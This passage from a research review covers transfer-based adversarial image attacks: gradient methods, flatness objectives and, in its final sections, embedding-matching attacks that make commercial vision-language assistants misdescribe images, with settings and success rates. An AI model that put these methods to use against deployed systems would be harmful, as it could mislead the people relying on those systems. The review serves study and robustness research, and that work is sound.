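Their diagnosis applies to FIA and NAA but less clearly to FMAA, which changes its weights at every step. It is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that early gradients transfer best. If importance computed late in an attack reflects the surrogate's peculiarities, taking several steps in feature space could overfit just as taking several steps in pixel space does.

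The black-box feature attack (BFA), which *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) cites alongside P2FA, has the related aim of separating features that only the surrogate uses from those that unseen networks also use.

### Whether these attacks find shared features

The experiments show that averaged feature gradients give better attack directions than raw ones, but they are much weaker evidence that averaging identifies features other networks share.

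The FIA paper illustrates its claim with attention maps, which highlight the image regions that influence a network's decision. After the attack, both the surrogate and the target network focused on the background instead of the object. But a network that misclassifies an image often focuses on different regions, whichever attack caused the error.

The comparison of weights is better evidence, since the averaged gradient clearly beat the raw one. But averaging reduces noise in any gradient, including an ordinary input gradient, and Jiang and Chen explained the benefit of random resizing the same way. A useful control would average the input gradient over the same masked copies without a feature loss, but FIA's baselines did not include one. Admix, the closest method to this control, averages many more gradients than FIA without transferring better, which suggests that FIA benefits from something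 besides averaging, though not necessarily from shared features.

Tests of different layers favour the inventors' explanation. FIA and NAA both transferred best when they attacked middle layers, as one would expect if networks share their middle features. NAA's attacks on the deepest layers fooled the surrogate best but transferred less well. But ILPD is much less sensitive to the choice of layer. Its success rate averaged more than 53% at each of the first eleven positions in ResNet-50, including the first layer, which is too early to represent whole objects. Weakening the feature change there is much like weakening the change to the pixels, so most of ILPD's benefit may come from computing gradients near the original image.

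NAA's ablations also fit poorly with the idea that a few features decide the outcome. Zhang and colleagues tried functions that emphasised neurons with large attributions, such as squares and exponentials, and others that favoured small ones. Neither kind beat the plain sum, which already favours neurons with large gradients, and putting more emphasis on the most important neurons weakened the attack. The attack also worked best when positive and negative attributions had equal weight.

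Another possible explanation is the overall size of the perturbation. Fixed weights keep pushing the features in one direction, so successive pixel changes may cancel each other less and add up to a larger perturbation. FIA, NAA, FMAA and RPA all limited only the largest change to any pixel, and Chen and colleagues had found that perturbations within such a limit can differ greatly in overall size.

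Some evidence for shared features comes from changing the surrogate instead of the attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares networks with and without adversarial training using integrated gradients, the path method that NAA builds on. The adversarially trained networks relied more on whole objects and less on local texture or background, and attacks built on one of them transferred well to others. The paper attributes this transfer to the similar features that adversarial training produces. But Jiang and Chen found that adversarial training made one ResNet-50's gradients much less noisy, so cleaner gradients could also explain part of the result.

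## Gradient methods after momentum: look-ahead, variance and flat maxima

Some researchers continued to work on the update rule while others transformed images or attacked features. Gradient attacks from 2019 on mostly kept MI-FGSM's running total of gradients but computed the gradients at different points. They first used one point slightly ahead of the current image, then many points around it. From 2022, researchers also designed attacks to keep the loss high throughout a region around the adversarial example.

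### Computing the gradient ahead of the image

Lin and colleagues combined their scaled copies with an update rule based on Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a 1983 method from numerical optimisation. MI-FGSM computes the gradient at the current image, although the running total already indicates roughly where the image will move next. The Nesterov version, NI-FGSM, first jumps in that direction and computes the gradient there:

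$$x_t^{nes} = x_t + \alpha\,\mu\,g_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu\,g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{nes},y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t^{nes},y)\rVert_1}$$

It then updates $x_t$ with the sign of $g_{t+1}$, as MI-FGSM does.

Suppose the loss peaks when a certain pixel has the value 110, with a gradient of +0.6 below that value and −0.6 above it. The pixel is at 109.5, its running total of gradients is 1, the step size is 1.6 and $\mu=1$. MI-FGSM adds 0.6 to the total and moves the pixel past the peak. The total becomes negative only after three negative gradients, so the pixel reaches 114.3 before it turns back. NI-FGSM computes the gradient at the look-ahead point, 111.1, where it is negative, so the total falls to 0.4. The pixel still moves to 111.1, but it turns back on the next step.

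The example uses totals close to 1, but the published formula makes them far smaller. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so dividing a gradient by its L1 norm leaves entries with an average absolute value of about 0.000004, and the look-ahead jump would be almost zero. Dividing by the gradient's average absolute value instead would leave every sign in MI-FGSM unchanged and make the jump about as long as a real step. Working implementations presumably do something similar.

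With Inception v3 as the surrogate, NI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM for the same number of iterations, over a range from 4 to 16.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, asked whether the running total is the best direction for the jump, since it contains many old gradients. Their PI-FGSM jumps along the previous step's gradient alone. Their EMI-FGSM places 11 evenly spaced points on a line through the current image, in the direction of the previous step's average gradient, and averages the gradients at all of them. Some of these points lie behind the image, so the attack no longer strictly looks ahead. The success rates with Inception v3 as the surrogate, in percent:

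| Attack | Where it computes gradients | Gradients per step | Inception v4 | Ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | At the image | 1 | 44.5 | 6.5 |
| NI-FGSM | Ahead, along the running total | 1 | 51.9 | 5.7 |
| PI-FGSM | Ahead, along the previous gradient | 1 | 60.2 | 6.5 |
| EMI-FGSM | On a line along the previous average gradient | 11 | 72.7 | 10.9 |

The first three attacks use the same amount of computation, so PI-FGSM's gain of nearly 16 points over MI-FGSM on Inception v4 must come from where it computes the gradient. Looking ahead brought no gain against the ensemble-trained network.

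The group also tried random points around the image instead of points on a line. This version transferred considerably worse to undefended networks but slightly better to adversarially trained ones. However, the random points came from a very small neighbourhood, differing from the current image by at most 1.6 per pixel value.

### Variance tuning

Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, sampled a much larger neighbourhood. They define the gradient variance of an image as the average gradient of $N$ random neighbours minus the gradient at the image itself:

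$$V(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x J(x+r_i,y)-\nabla_x J(x,y)$$

Each entry of the noise $r_i$ is a random number between $-\beta\epsilon$ and $\beta\epsilon$. With $\beta=1.5$ and a perturbation limit of $\epsilon=16$, a neighbour can differ from the current image by up to 24 per pixel value, while the finished adversarial example may differ from the original by at most 16. $V$ has one entry per pixel value, and the entries can be negative, so it is not a variance in the statistical sense.

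Each step of the attack, VMI-FGSM, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Add the $V$ saved from the previous step. (At the first step, $V$ is zero.)
3. Divide the sum by its L1 norm, add it to the running total and save the total's signs for the update.
4. Sample 20 neighbours of the current image and compute a new $V$ for the next step.
5. Move the image by $\alpha$ according to the saved signs.

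Suppose a two-pixel image had a gradient of (5, −1) at the previous step, and the average gradient over its neighbours was (2, 1). $V$ is the average minus the gradient, or (−3, 2). If the gradient at the current image is (4, −1), adding $V$ gives a corrected gradient of (1, 1), which changes the sign of the second pixel's entry. If the gradient had stayed at (5, −1), the corrected gradient would have equalled the neighbours' average. Variance tuning therefore replaces the gradient at one point with approximately the average over the previous step's neighbourhood, adjusted for how the gradient has changed since.

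Wang and He took the idea from methods that reduce noise in stochastic gradient descent, which trains a model on a random part of the data at each step. The comparison is loose, because an attacker who uses the same surrogate at every step has no such sampling noise. The neighbouring points can instead correct a gradient that changes sharply over short distances.

The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images, ten steps and a perturbation limit of 16. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 43.6% to 71.7% against Inception v4, and from 6.2% to 17.5% against the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2. It raised NI-FGSM's success rate against the same two models from 51.7% to 76.5% and from 6.0% to 18.8%. All four attacks fooled the surrogate on every image.

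The gains shrank when the attack was already strong. Wang and He combined the updates with random resizing, gradient blurring and scaled copies, built examples on four surrogates and tested them on nine defences. Variance tuning raised the average from 85.1% to 88.9% with momentum, and from 83.5% to 90.1% with Nesterov updates. (The paper's abstract gives 85.1% as the size of the improvement, but that figure is the momentum baseline's average.)

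Variance tuning computes 21 gradients per step, compared with one for MI-FGSM, and Wang and He did not compare it with another attack that uses as many. Success rose quickly as the number of neighbours increased to about 20, then slowly beyond that. Even a very small neighbourhood, with $\beta=0.2$, raised success a great deal. Transfer to undefended networks peaked at $\beta=1.5$, but transfer to adversarially trained networks was still rising at that value.

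### Gradient update or input transformation?

A neighbour in variance tuning is the current image with random noise added. Averaging the gradients of 20 such neighbours is much like averaging over 20 resized or rotated copies, with noise as the transformation. Long and colleagues presented their spectrum simulation attack, which also adds noise to every copy, as an input transformation. Wang and He presented variance tuning as a gradient method because they use the neighbours to correct the gradient at the image itself.

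The boundary between gradient-based attacks and input transformations is unclear. For example, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) lists Admix under input transformations in its review of earlier work but among gradient-based attacks in its experiments.

Their own attack, the Gradient Relevance Attack (GRA), keeps the noisy neighbours but objects to using a correction from the previous step, when the image was different. It samples around the current image instead. Let $G$ be the gradient at the image, $\bar G$ the average over its neighbours, and $s$ the cosine similarity of the two. GRA adds

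$$s\,G+(1-s)\,\bar G$$

to the running total, after normalising it. If the two gradients agree closely, the attack mostly keeps $G$. If $s$ is 0.2, the neighbours' average gets 80% of the weight.

GRA also shortens the step for a pixel value each time the sign of its running total changes. Zhu and colleagues introduced this after finding that more than half of the signs still changed between steps at the end of an MI-FGSM or Admix attack. A pixel value that keeps reversing direction is probably jumping back and forth across its best value.

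With Inception v3 as the surrogate, GRA fooled Inception v4 87.1% of the time, compared with 71.7% for variance tuning, which uses the same number of gradients per step. Against the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2, the rates were 39.8% and 17.5%. Two things weaken this comparison. The figures for variance tuning are identical to those Wang and He had published, so Zhu and colleagues may not have rerun it. GRA also samples neighbours whose pixel values differ by up to 56, while variance tuning's limit is 24, and Wang and He had already found that larger neighbourhoods help against defended networks.

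Zhu and colleagues also measured the size of the perturbations in earlier attacks. Under a limit of 16, the average pixel change was between 10 and 11 for MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM, their variance-tuned versions and Admix. Yet the published success rates of these attacks range from about 44% to 83% when adversarial images made on Inception v3 are tested on Inception v4. Larger perturbations therefore cannot explain most of the gain from sampling neighbours.

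### From high peaks to flat ones

Momentum was meant to help an attack escape poor local maxima of the surrogate's loss. Later designers tried to explain what makes a maximum poor by borrowing an observation about training. Models often perform better on new data if small changes to their parameters hardly affect the training loss. By analogy, the flatness hypothesis is that an adversarial example should transfer better if small changes to the image hardly lower the surrogate's loss.

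Suppose a surrogate's loss has two peaks. The sharp one reaches 10 but falls to 2 one step away on either side, while the broad one reaches 8 and falls only to 7. An ordinary attack tends toward the sharp peak because it is higher. But if the target's loss surface has the same shape shifted by one step, the example on the broad peak transfers better, with a loss of 7 on the target compared with 2 for the example on the sharp peak.

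An attacker can build this preference into the objective by maximizing the lowest loss within one step, which is 2 for the sharp peak and 7 for the broad one. Another option is to maximize the average loss over the peak and the two points beside it, which is 4.7 for the sharp peak and 7.3 for the broad one. Subtracting a penalty for steepness also works if the penalty is heavy enough. The loss falls by 8 per step from the sharp peak and by 1 from the broad one, so subtracting half the steepness from the height leaves 6 for the sharp peak and 7.5 for the broad one.

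### Reverse Adversarial Perturbation

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, used the lowest loss in the neighbourhood. For an untargeted attack, their method (RAP) solves

$$\max_{x^{adv}}\ \min_{\lVert n\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon_n} J(x^{adv}+n,\,y)$$

At each step, an inner attack searches for the small perturbation $n$ that best restores the correct label. The outer attack then updates $x^{adv}$ using the gradient computed at $x^{adv}+n$. Qin and colleagues usually let $n$ change each pixel value by up to 16, the same limit as for the adversarial example. They ran 400 outer steps and got better results by skipping the inner attack for the first 100, because making an example resist reversal achieves little while the example is still weak.

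With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, RAP raised MI-FGSM's success rate against Inception v3 from 50.3% to 75.9%, and the late start raised it to 77.4%. Over all pairs of networks, RAP added 16.3 points to MI-FGSM and 9.6 to I-FGSM. But I-FGSM examples built on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly less often with RAP (53.0%) than without it (53.7%).

The group also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, using 500 images, each with a target label. They counted an attack as successful if the ten labels the service returned included the target or one with a similar meaning. An attack combining momentum, gradient blurring, random resizing and Admix succeeded on 232 images, and adding RAP with the late start raised this to 342.

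### Penalizing Gradient Norm

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, penalised steepness instead. Their attack, Penalizing Gradient Norm (PGN), starts from the objective

$$\max_{x^{adv}}\ \Big[J(x^{adv},y)-\lambda\max_{x'}\lVert\nabla_x J(x',y)\rVert_2\Big]$$

where $x'$ ranges over a neighbourhood of $x^{adv}$. Finding the steepest point in it would take too long, so the attack draws a random $x'$ and uses it in both terms.

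The gradient of the penalty still involves the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The attack needs only the product of this matrix with a single direction, which it estimates from the difference between two gradients a short distance $\alpha$ apart. Let $v$ be the direction in which the loss falls fastest at $x'$. The update then becomes a weighted average of two ordinary gradients:

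$$(1-\delta)\,\nabla_x J(x',y)+\delta\,\nabla_x J(x'+\alpha v,y),\qquad \delta=\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}$$

PGN takes its second gradient at a point where the loss should be lower, unlike NI-FGSM, which steps ahead in the direction that raises the loss. Weighting PGN's two gradients equally ($\delta=0.5$) worked best. At each step, PGN computes this weighted gradient for 20 neighbours of the current image, whose pixel values each differ from it by up to 48, and adds the average to a running total.

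Ge and colleagues compared PGN with most of the attacks above on 1,000 images, using Inception v3 as the surrogate. The next table lists the success rates in percent and the number of gradients, which follows from each attack's settings.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Inception v4 | Ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 51.0 | 10.9 |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 61.4 | 11.5 |
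| EMI-FGSM | 110 | 80.7 | 17.0 |
| Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) | 210 | 74.8 | 25.0 |
| RAP | about 3,400 | 84.5 | 31.9 |
| PGN | 400 | 90.6 | 45.3 |

PGN beat RAP with far less computation, so computing more gradients doesn't always improve transfer. EMI-FGSM did better than variance tuning on the undefended network but worse on the defended one. This matches Wang and colleagues' finding that sampling points on a line works better against undefended targets, while sampling random neighbours works better against defended ones.

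PGN can also be combined with input transformations, but the benefit depends on the transformation. Adding the spectrum simulation attack changed PGN's success rate from 90.6% to 89.9% against Inception v4, and from 45.3% to 47.1% against the defended network. Adding gradient blurring raised the rate against the defended network to 65.5%. Spectrum simulation already averages over noisy copies, so it may largely duplicate the effect of PGN's neighbours, while blurring works differently.

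### Maximin Expected Flatness

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) sorted these attacks in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* by whether they measure the loss or its gradient, and by whether they use the worst point in a neighbourhood or the average over it. Some attacks in the average group maximise the mean loss over random neighbours, which is the same as averaging the loss over noisy copies of the image.

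Qiu and colleagues ran four flatness attacks for 100 iterations on 100 images. After success levelled off, the cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.10 to 0.25 in the worst-point attacks and 0.38 to 0.88 in the average-based ones. They concluded that worst-point attacks keep jumping between steep spots, while average-based attacks settle too early on a mediocre plateau.

The Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF) attack looks for the nearby neighbourhood with the lowest average loss and changes the image to raise that average. It also reuses gradients from one stage in the next, which halves the computation. In tests on 22 models, MEF's average success rate was 4 percentage points higher than PGN's with half the computation and 8 points higher with the same amount. The second comparison is more informative because few earlier papers in this line of work held computation fixed.

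### Does flatness cause transfer?

Ge and colleagues tested the hypothesis most directly by adding the gradient penalty to existing attacks, with one random neighbour per step. Average success on unseen networks rose by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 for MI-FGSM, which they considered strong support. But full PGN's success rate on Inception v4 is almost 40 points higher than MI-FGSM's, so most of its advantage probably comes from averaging over many neighbours. Averaging steers the attack towards flat regions and also removes noise from the gradient, and either effect could explain the better transfer.

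The plots of flat loss surfaces in these papers are weaker evidence. Ge and colleagues plotted the surrogate's loss around adversarial examples for two images, along two random directions. In a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the steepest one. The loss can therefore look flat in such a plot and still fall quickly in another direction.

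Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory connecting flatness to transfer. In 2024, Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory*, derived one and concluded that greater flatness does not guarantee better transfer. Let $D$ be the target's loss minus the surrogate's loss on the same image, $\delta$ the perturbation, and $F$ the probability that the surrogate assigns to the correct label. Their bound has the form

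$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(x+\delta)^2\big]\le M+(1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\delta\rVert^2\lVert\nabla\log F(x+\delta)\rVert^2\big]+2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert\delta\rVert^2\sum_i\big|\nabla^2_{ii}\log F(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

The first term, $M$, depends on how much the two models differ on unaltered images, and $C$ is at most 1. The second term measures steepness at the adversarial example, and the third measures curvature, which is how fast the steepness changes. An attacker who reduces only the steepness may leave the curvature high. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\sin(x^2)$. At its first peak, where $x^2=\pi/2$, the slope is zero but the second derivative is about −6.3, so the function falls quickly on both sides.

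The argument corrects a careless definition of flatness more than it refutes the hypothesis. In the two-peak example, the slope is zero at the top of both peaks, and the broad one is better because the loss stays high around it. RAP and PGN already take a neighbourhood into account. Fan and colleagues' attack penalises the average gradient size at random points around the image. This is close to PGN's objective, although they describe earlier penalties as acting only on the adversarial example itself.

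The gap between the two losses may be small even when its upper bound is high. The theorem also applies only when $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ is small, but on a 299 by 299 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual perturbation limit allows it to reach about 1,000. A small gap is useful only if the surrogate's loss is high. For example, an unaltered image that both models classify correctly may lie in a very flat region and have a tiny gap.

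Qiu and colleagues claim the first proof that links flatness to transfer. They show that greater average flatness reduces the discrepancy between models, and they identify flatness of the loss itself as the main contributor. Their result is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding of Fan and colleagues, because flatness can reduce one part of the difference between two models without removing the rest.

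Flatness alone may not be enough for transfer. The two-peak case assumed that the target's surface was a shifted copy of the surrogate's. If the target instead had a loss of 3 everywhere on the broad peak and 9 at the top of the sharp one, the adversarial example on the broad peak would transfer worse. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* ties transfer both to flatness and to how close the example lies to a local optimum of each model.

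Recent attacks mostly refine the definition of flatness. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2024) adjusts both the surrogate's parameters and the image to reach a flat region. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) argues that RAP and PGN ignore curvature, and adds a curvature term to the objective. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses two orders of information about the loss to avoid regions whose flatness is misleading. Tao, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, measure flatness along the path to the optimum as well as around it. They still start from a "strong correlation" between the shape of the loss surface and transfer. To show that flatness causes transfer, an experiment would have to vary flatness while holding constant the surrogate's loss,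 the perturbation size and the number of averaged gradients.

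## Attacks on vision-language models, 2023 to 2026

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. In most such models, an image encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model uses these and the question to write the answer. Because the answer is free text, the model has no fixed list of labels from which an attacker could compute a classification loss.

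Attackers of vision-language models use embeddings, in which a network summarizes a whole image or text as one list of numbers. CLIP, a widely used family of public encoders, gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. An attacker can use a CLIP encoder as the surrogate and alter a photograph of a dog until its embedding resembles that of a car, in the hope that an unseen model will describe a car. Such attacks are targeted, the kind that had transferred worst between ImageNet classifiers. Sabour and colleagues, and later Inkawhich and colleagues, had already altered images to imitate another image's features, but inside classifiers.

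### Matching a text or matching an image

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared two losses. Let $f$ be an image encoder, $g$ the matching text encoder and $c$ the text that the attacker wants the model to produce. The first attack brings the image's embedding close to the text's:

$$\max_{x^{adv}}\ f(x^{adv})\cdot g(c)$$

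The second uses a text-to-image generator $h$, such as Stable Diffusion, to make a picture of the target text, and matches that picture instead:

$$\max_{x^{adv}}\ f(x^{adv})\cdot f(h(c))$$

They altered ImageNet photographs by at most 8 per pixel value over 100 steps and drew the target texts at random from a collection of captions. They asked six open models what each image contained, then measured how similar the answer was to the target text, using the average of five CLIP text encoders. A higher score means a more similar answer:

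| Model | Unaltered image | Matching the text | Matching a picture | Matching a picture, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Matching an image to a generated picture of the target text transferred better to all six models than matching it to the text itself, although matching the text did far better on the surrogates. On one CLIP encoder, images from the text-matching attack reached a similarity of 0.570 to the target text, while generated pictures of that text reached 0.313. The attack evidently raised the surrogate's score without making the image resemble the target to other models. Zhao, Pang and colleagues attributed this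 weaker transfer to overfitting.

Transfer alone achieved little against LLaVA and Img2Prompt. The large gains in the last column come from an attack that no longer relies purely on transfer. At each step, it sends the target model 100 slightly changed images and compares the model's answers with the target text. The high score on BLIP may not reflect transfer either, because BLIP was one of the surrogates. The study set no threshold for success, so its scores don't measure how often a model described the wrong scene.

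### Random crops and several encoders

Commercial models were harder to fool. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 attack on Google's Bard that succeeded 22% of the time. The attack combined Long and colleagues' frequency-based spectrum simulation with a search for flat maxima across several surrogate models.

When Li and colleagues examined failed attacks, they found that the perturbations were spread almost evenly over the image and had little recognisable structure. The target models often gave vague answers, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Their own attack, M-Attack, therefore concentrates on parts of the image. At each of 300 steps, it crops the adversarial image at random, enlarges the crop to full size and moves its embedding towards that of the target image, which it usually crops as well. With $C$ and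 $C'$ for the two random crops and $f_1,\dots,f_K$ for the surrogates, it maximises

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(f_k(C(x^{adv})),\,f_k(C'(x^{target}))\big)$$

The attack uses three CLIP encoders as surrogates, updates the image with plain I-FGSM, and limits the perturbation to 16. Each crop keeps between 50% and 100% of the image's area. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the smallest square crop is about 158 pixels wide, so every square crop includes the central 92 by 92 pixels. The centre therefore receives an update at every step, while the edges receive fewer, more varied updates.

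The main test used 100 images from the 2017 competition. Li and colleagues had each commercial model describe both the adversarial image and the target image, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counted as a success. M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best earlier attack, AnyAttack, which trains a network to produce perturbations, reached 42%, 48% and 23% against the same models. The picture-matching attack from 2023, with one surrogate and no cropping, reached at most 2%.

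M-Attack changed images less than AnyAttack did, with a root-mean-square change of about 9 on the 0-to-255 scale compared with about 13, so the overall size of the perturbation cannot explain its lead. But its success rate did depend on how much each pixel could change. At a limit of 8, success fell to 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude, and at a limit of 4 it fell to 26%, 11% and 1%.

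Models that reason before answering were no safer. M-Attack succeeded 94% of the time against OpenAI's o1. Against Claude 3.7, it succeeded 35% of the time with extended thinking and 37% without it. Li and colleagues suggest that the models reason only in text, after the same visual components have processed the image.

### What cropping contributes

Li and colleagues isolated the effect of cropping by comparing four versions of the attack, which cropped both images, only the adversarial image, only the target image, or neither. Cropping the target made little difference, but most attacks failed when the adversarial image was not cropped. The version without cropping made the surrogates' embeddings of the two whole images most similar, yet it transferred worst. Random cropping thus reduces overfitting to the surrogates, much as random resizing does in DI-FGSM.

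Rotating or shifting the adversarial image also worked fairly well, while random colour changes did much worse. The researchers concluded that the attack needs a transformation that isolates part of the image. When crops covered only 10% to 40% of the area, success fell to 57% on GPT-4o and to zero on Claude, so the transformation again works best at a particular strength.

The choice of surrogates was just as important. Using one encoder instead of three reduced success by about 40%. Leaving out one particular encoder cut success on Claude from 26% to 3% but barely affected GPT-4o. Momentum had no consistent effect, raising success on Gemini from 78% to 91% but lowering it on Claude from 29% to 20%.

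### What counts as a successful misdescription

The headline rates depend on a lenient threshold. In the instructions to the rating model, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means that two descriptions share a general theme but are "not highly similar". A shared main subject starts at 0.5. Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 images at several thresholds, with these success rates in percent:

| Threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
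|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8 | 76.3 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 61.4 | 44.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.7 | 39.9 | 28.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

A second measure gave similar results. The researchers labelled each target image by hand with several keywords and checked how many appeared in the model's description. GPT-4o's descriptions included at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of the images, but all of them for only 13%. M-Attack therefore often made GPT-4o name the wrong subject but seldom made it describe the whole target scene.

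Even so, a wrong answer alone isn't enough to pass the lenient threshold, since the 2023 attack almost never passed it. M-Attack's relative lead over AnyAttack on GPT-4o also grew at stricter thresholds, from about twice the success rate at 0.3 to more than seven times at 0.5.

### Less noisy gradients and newer models

Some of the same researchers later found a weakness in M-Attack. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of successive crops in the region the crops shared, and found them almost at right angles. One cause is that CLIP's vision transformers divide an image into a fixed grid of patches, so moving the crop slightly changes which pixels fall into each patch, which changes the gradient. Cropping the target image adds to the problem by changing the target embedding.

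Their M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. If one crop's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and the random parts of different crops' gradients have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the variance of an average over $K$ crops is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With ten crops and a correlation of 0.1, it falls to 19% of the original. The attack also replaces heavy cropping of the target with two similar images as extra targets, and adds momentum and a fourth encoder. At a perturbation limit of 16 and the lenient threshold of 0.3, these were the success rates on 100 image pairs, in percent:

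| Target model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 | 73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 | 99 |

More computation may explain part of M-Attack-V2's gain over M-Attack. Zhao, Li and colleagues report that M-Attack-V2 does better with 100 steps than M-Attack does with 500, but 100 steps with ten crops each require twice as many gradients from each encoder. Small differences between versions are also unreliable. Against GPT-6 Luna, the full attack succeeded 76% of the time in one comparison and 58% in another. Removing the averaging over crops lowered success by 11 to 14 points. Removing momentum lowered it by 12 points on GPT-6 Luna but raised it by 2 points on GPT-6 Astra.

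A newer model can be easier to fool than an older one. M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on the two OpenAI models in the table, but it rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two studies used different rating models, but that is unlikely to explain opposite shifts this large. Changes to the companies' image encoders could explain them, but outsiders cannot inspect the encoders.

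### Matching parts of the image as well as the whole

A single embedding leaves out much of an image's detail. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, therefore also match the features that an encoder computes for individual patches. Their attack, IAU-FOA, sorts each image's patch features into ten groups and pairs similar groups across the two images. If $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of group $i$ in the adversarial image and group $j$ in the target image, and $P_{ij}$ the weight of that pairing, the attack reduces

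$$\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,(1-S_{ij})$$

along with the distance between the whole-image embeddings. Groups without a good counterpart can receive less weight, so the attack doesn't force background patches to match something unrelated.

At each step, IAU-FOA averages five copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance, extending the scaled copies that Lin and colleagues introduced in 2019. Jia and colleagues compared this transformation with older ones in the same attack, using 100 image pairs and six commercial models. Average success was 67.5% with no such transformation, 81.8% with Admix and 85.5% with their own. Both transformations used five copies, so the number of copies doesn't explain the difference. Removing the patch matching lowered success to 69.2%, about as much as removing the transformation. The benefit of colour changes may not contradict the earlier finding that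 they work poorly, because the M-Attack experiments used them in place of cropping, while IAU-FOA probably adds them to other changes.

The group used a stricter threshold of 0.5 and 1,000 image pairs for its main comparison, and gave IAU-FOA and the attacks below the same five surrogates. MPCAttack, another 2026 attack, combines features from encoders trained in different ways. The success rates, in percent:

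| Target model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9 | 52.5 | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not tested | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |

The last three rows are the fairer test because Jia and colleagues chose some of IAU-FOA's settings, such as the number of groups, by measuring success on the first three models and three others. An attacker relying only on transfer could not do this. IAU-FOA still led on the newer models, but by only about seven points on Claude Opus 5.

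Simple image processing gave limited protection. Across the six commercial models, JPEG compression lowered IAU-FOA's success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%.

Attacks still rarely produce close copies of the target description. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that, at a success threshold of 0.9, its attack succeeded 3.8% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.3% and 3.0% for M-Attack.

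### Changing the input or changing the representation

Embedding-matching attacks compute their loss from a network's internal representation of an image, and they transfer. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on representations generally do not transfer. The two findings are compatible because Gupta's group uses the term for attacks that add a perturbation directly to the values inside a network, while embedding-matching attacks change only pixels.

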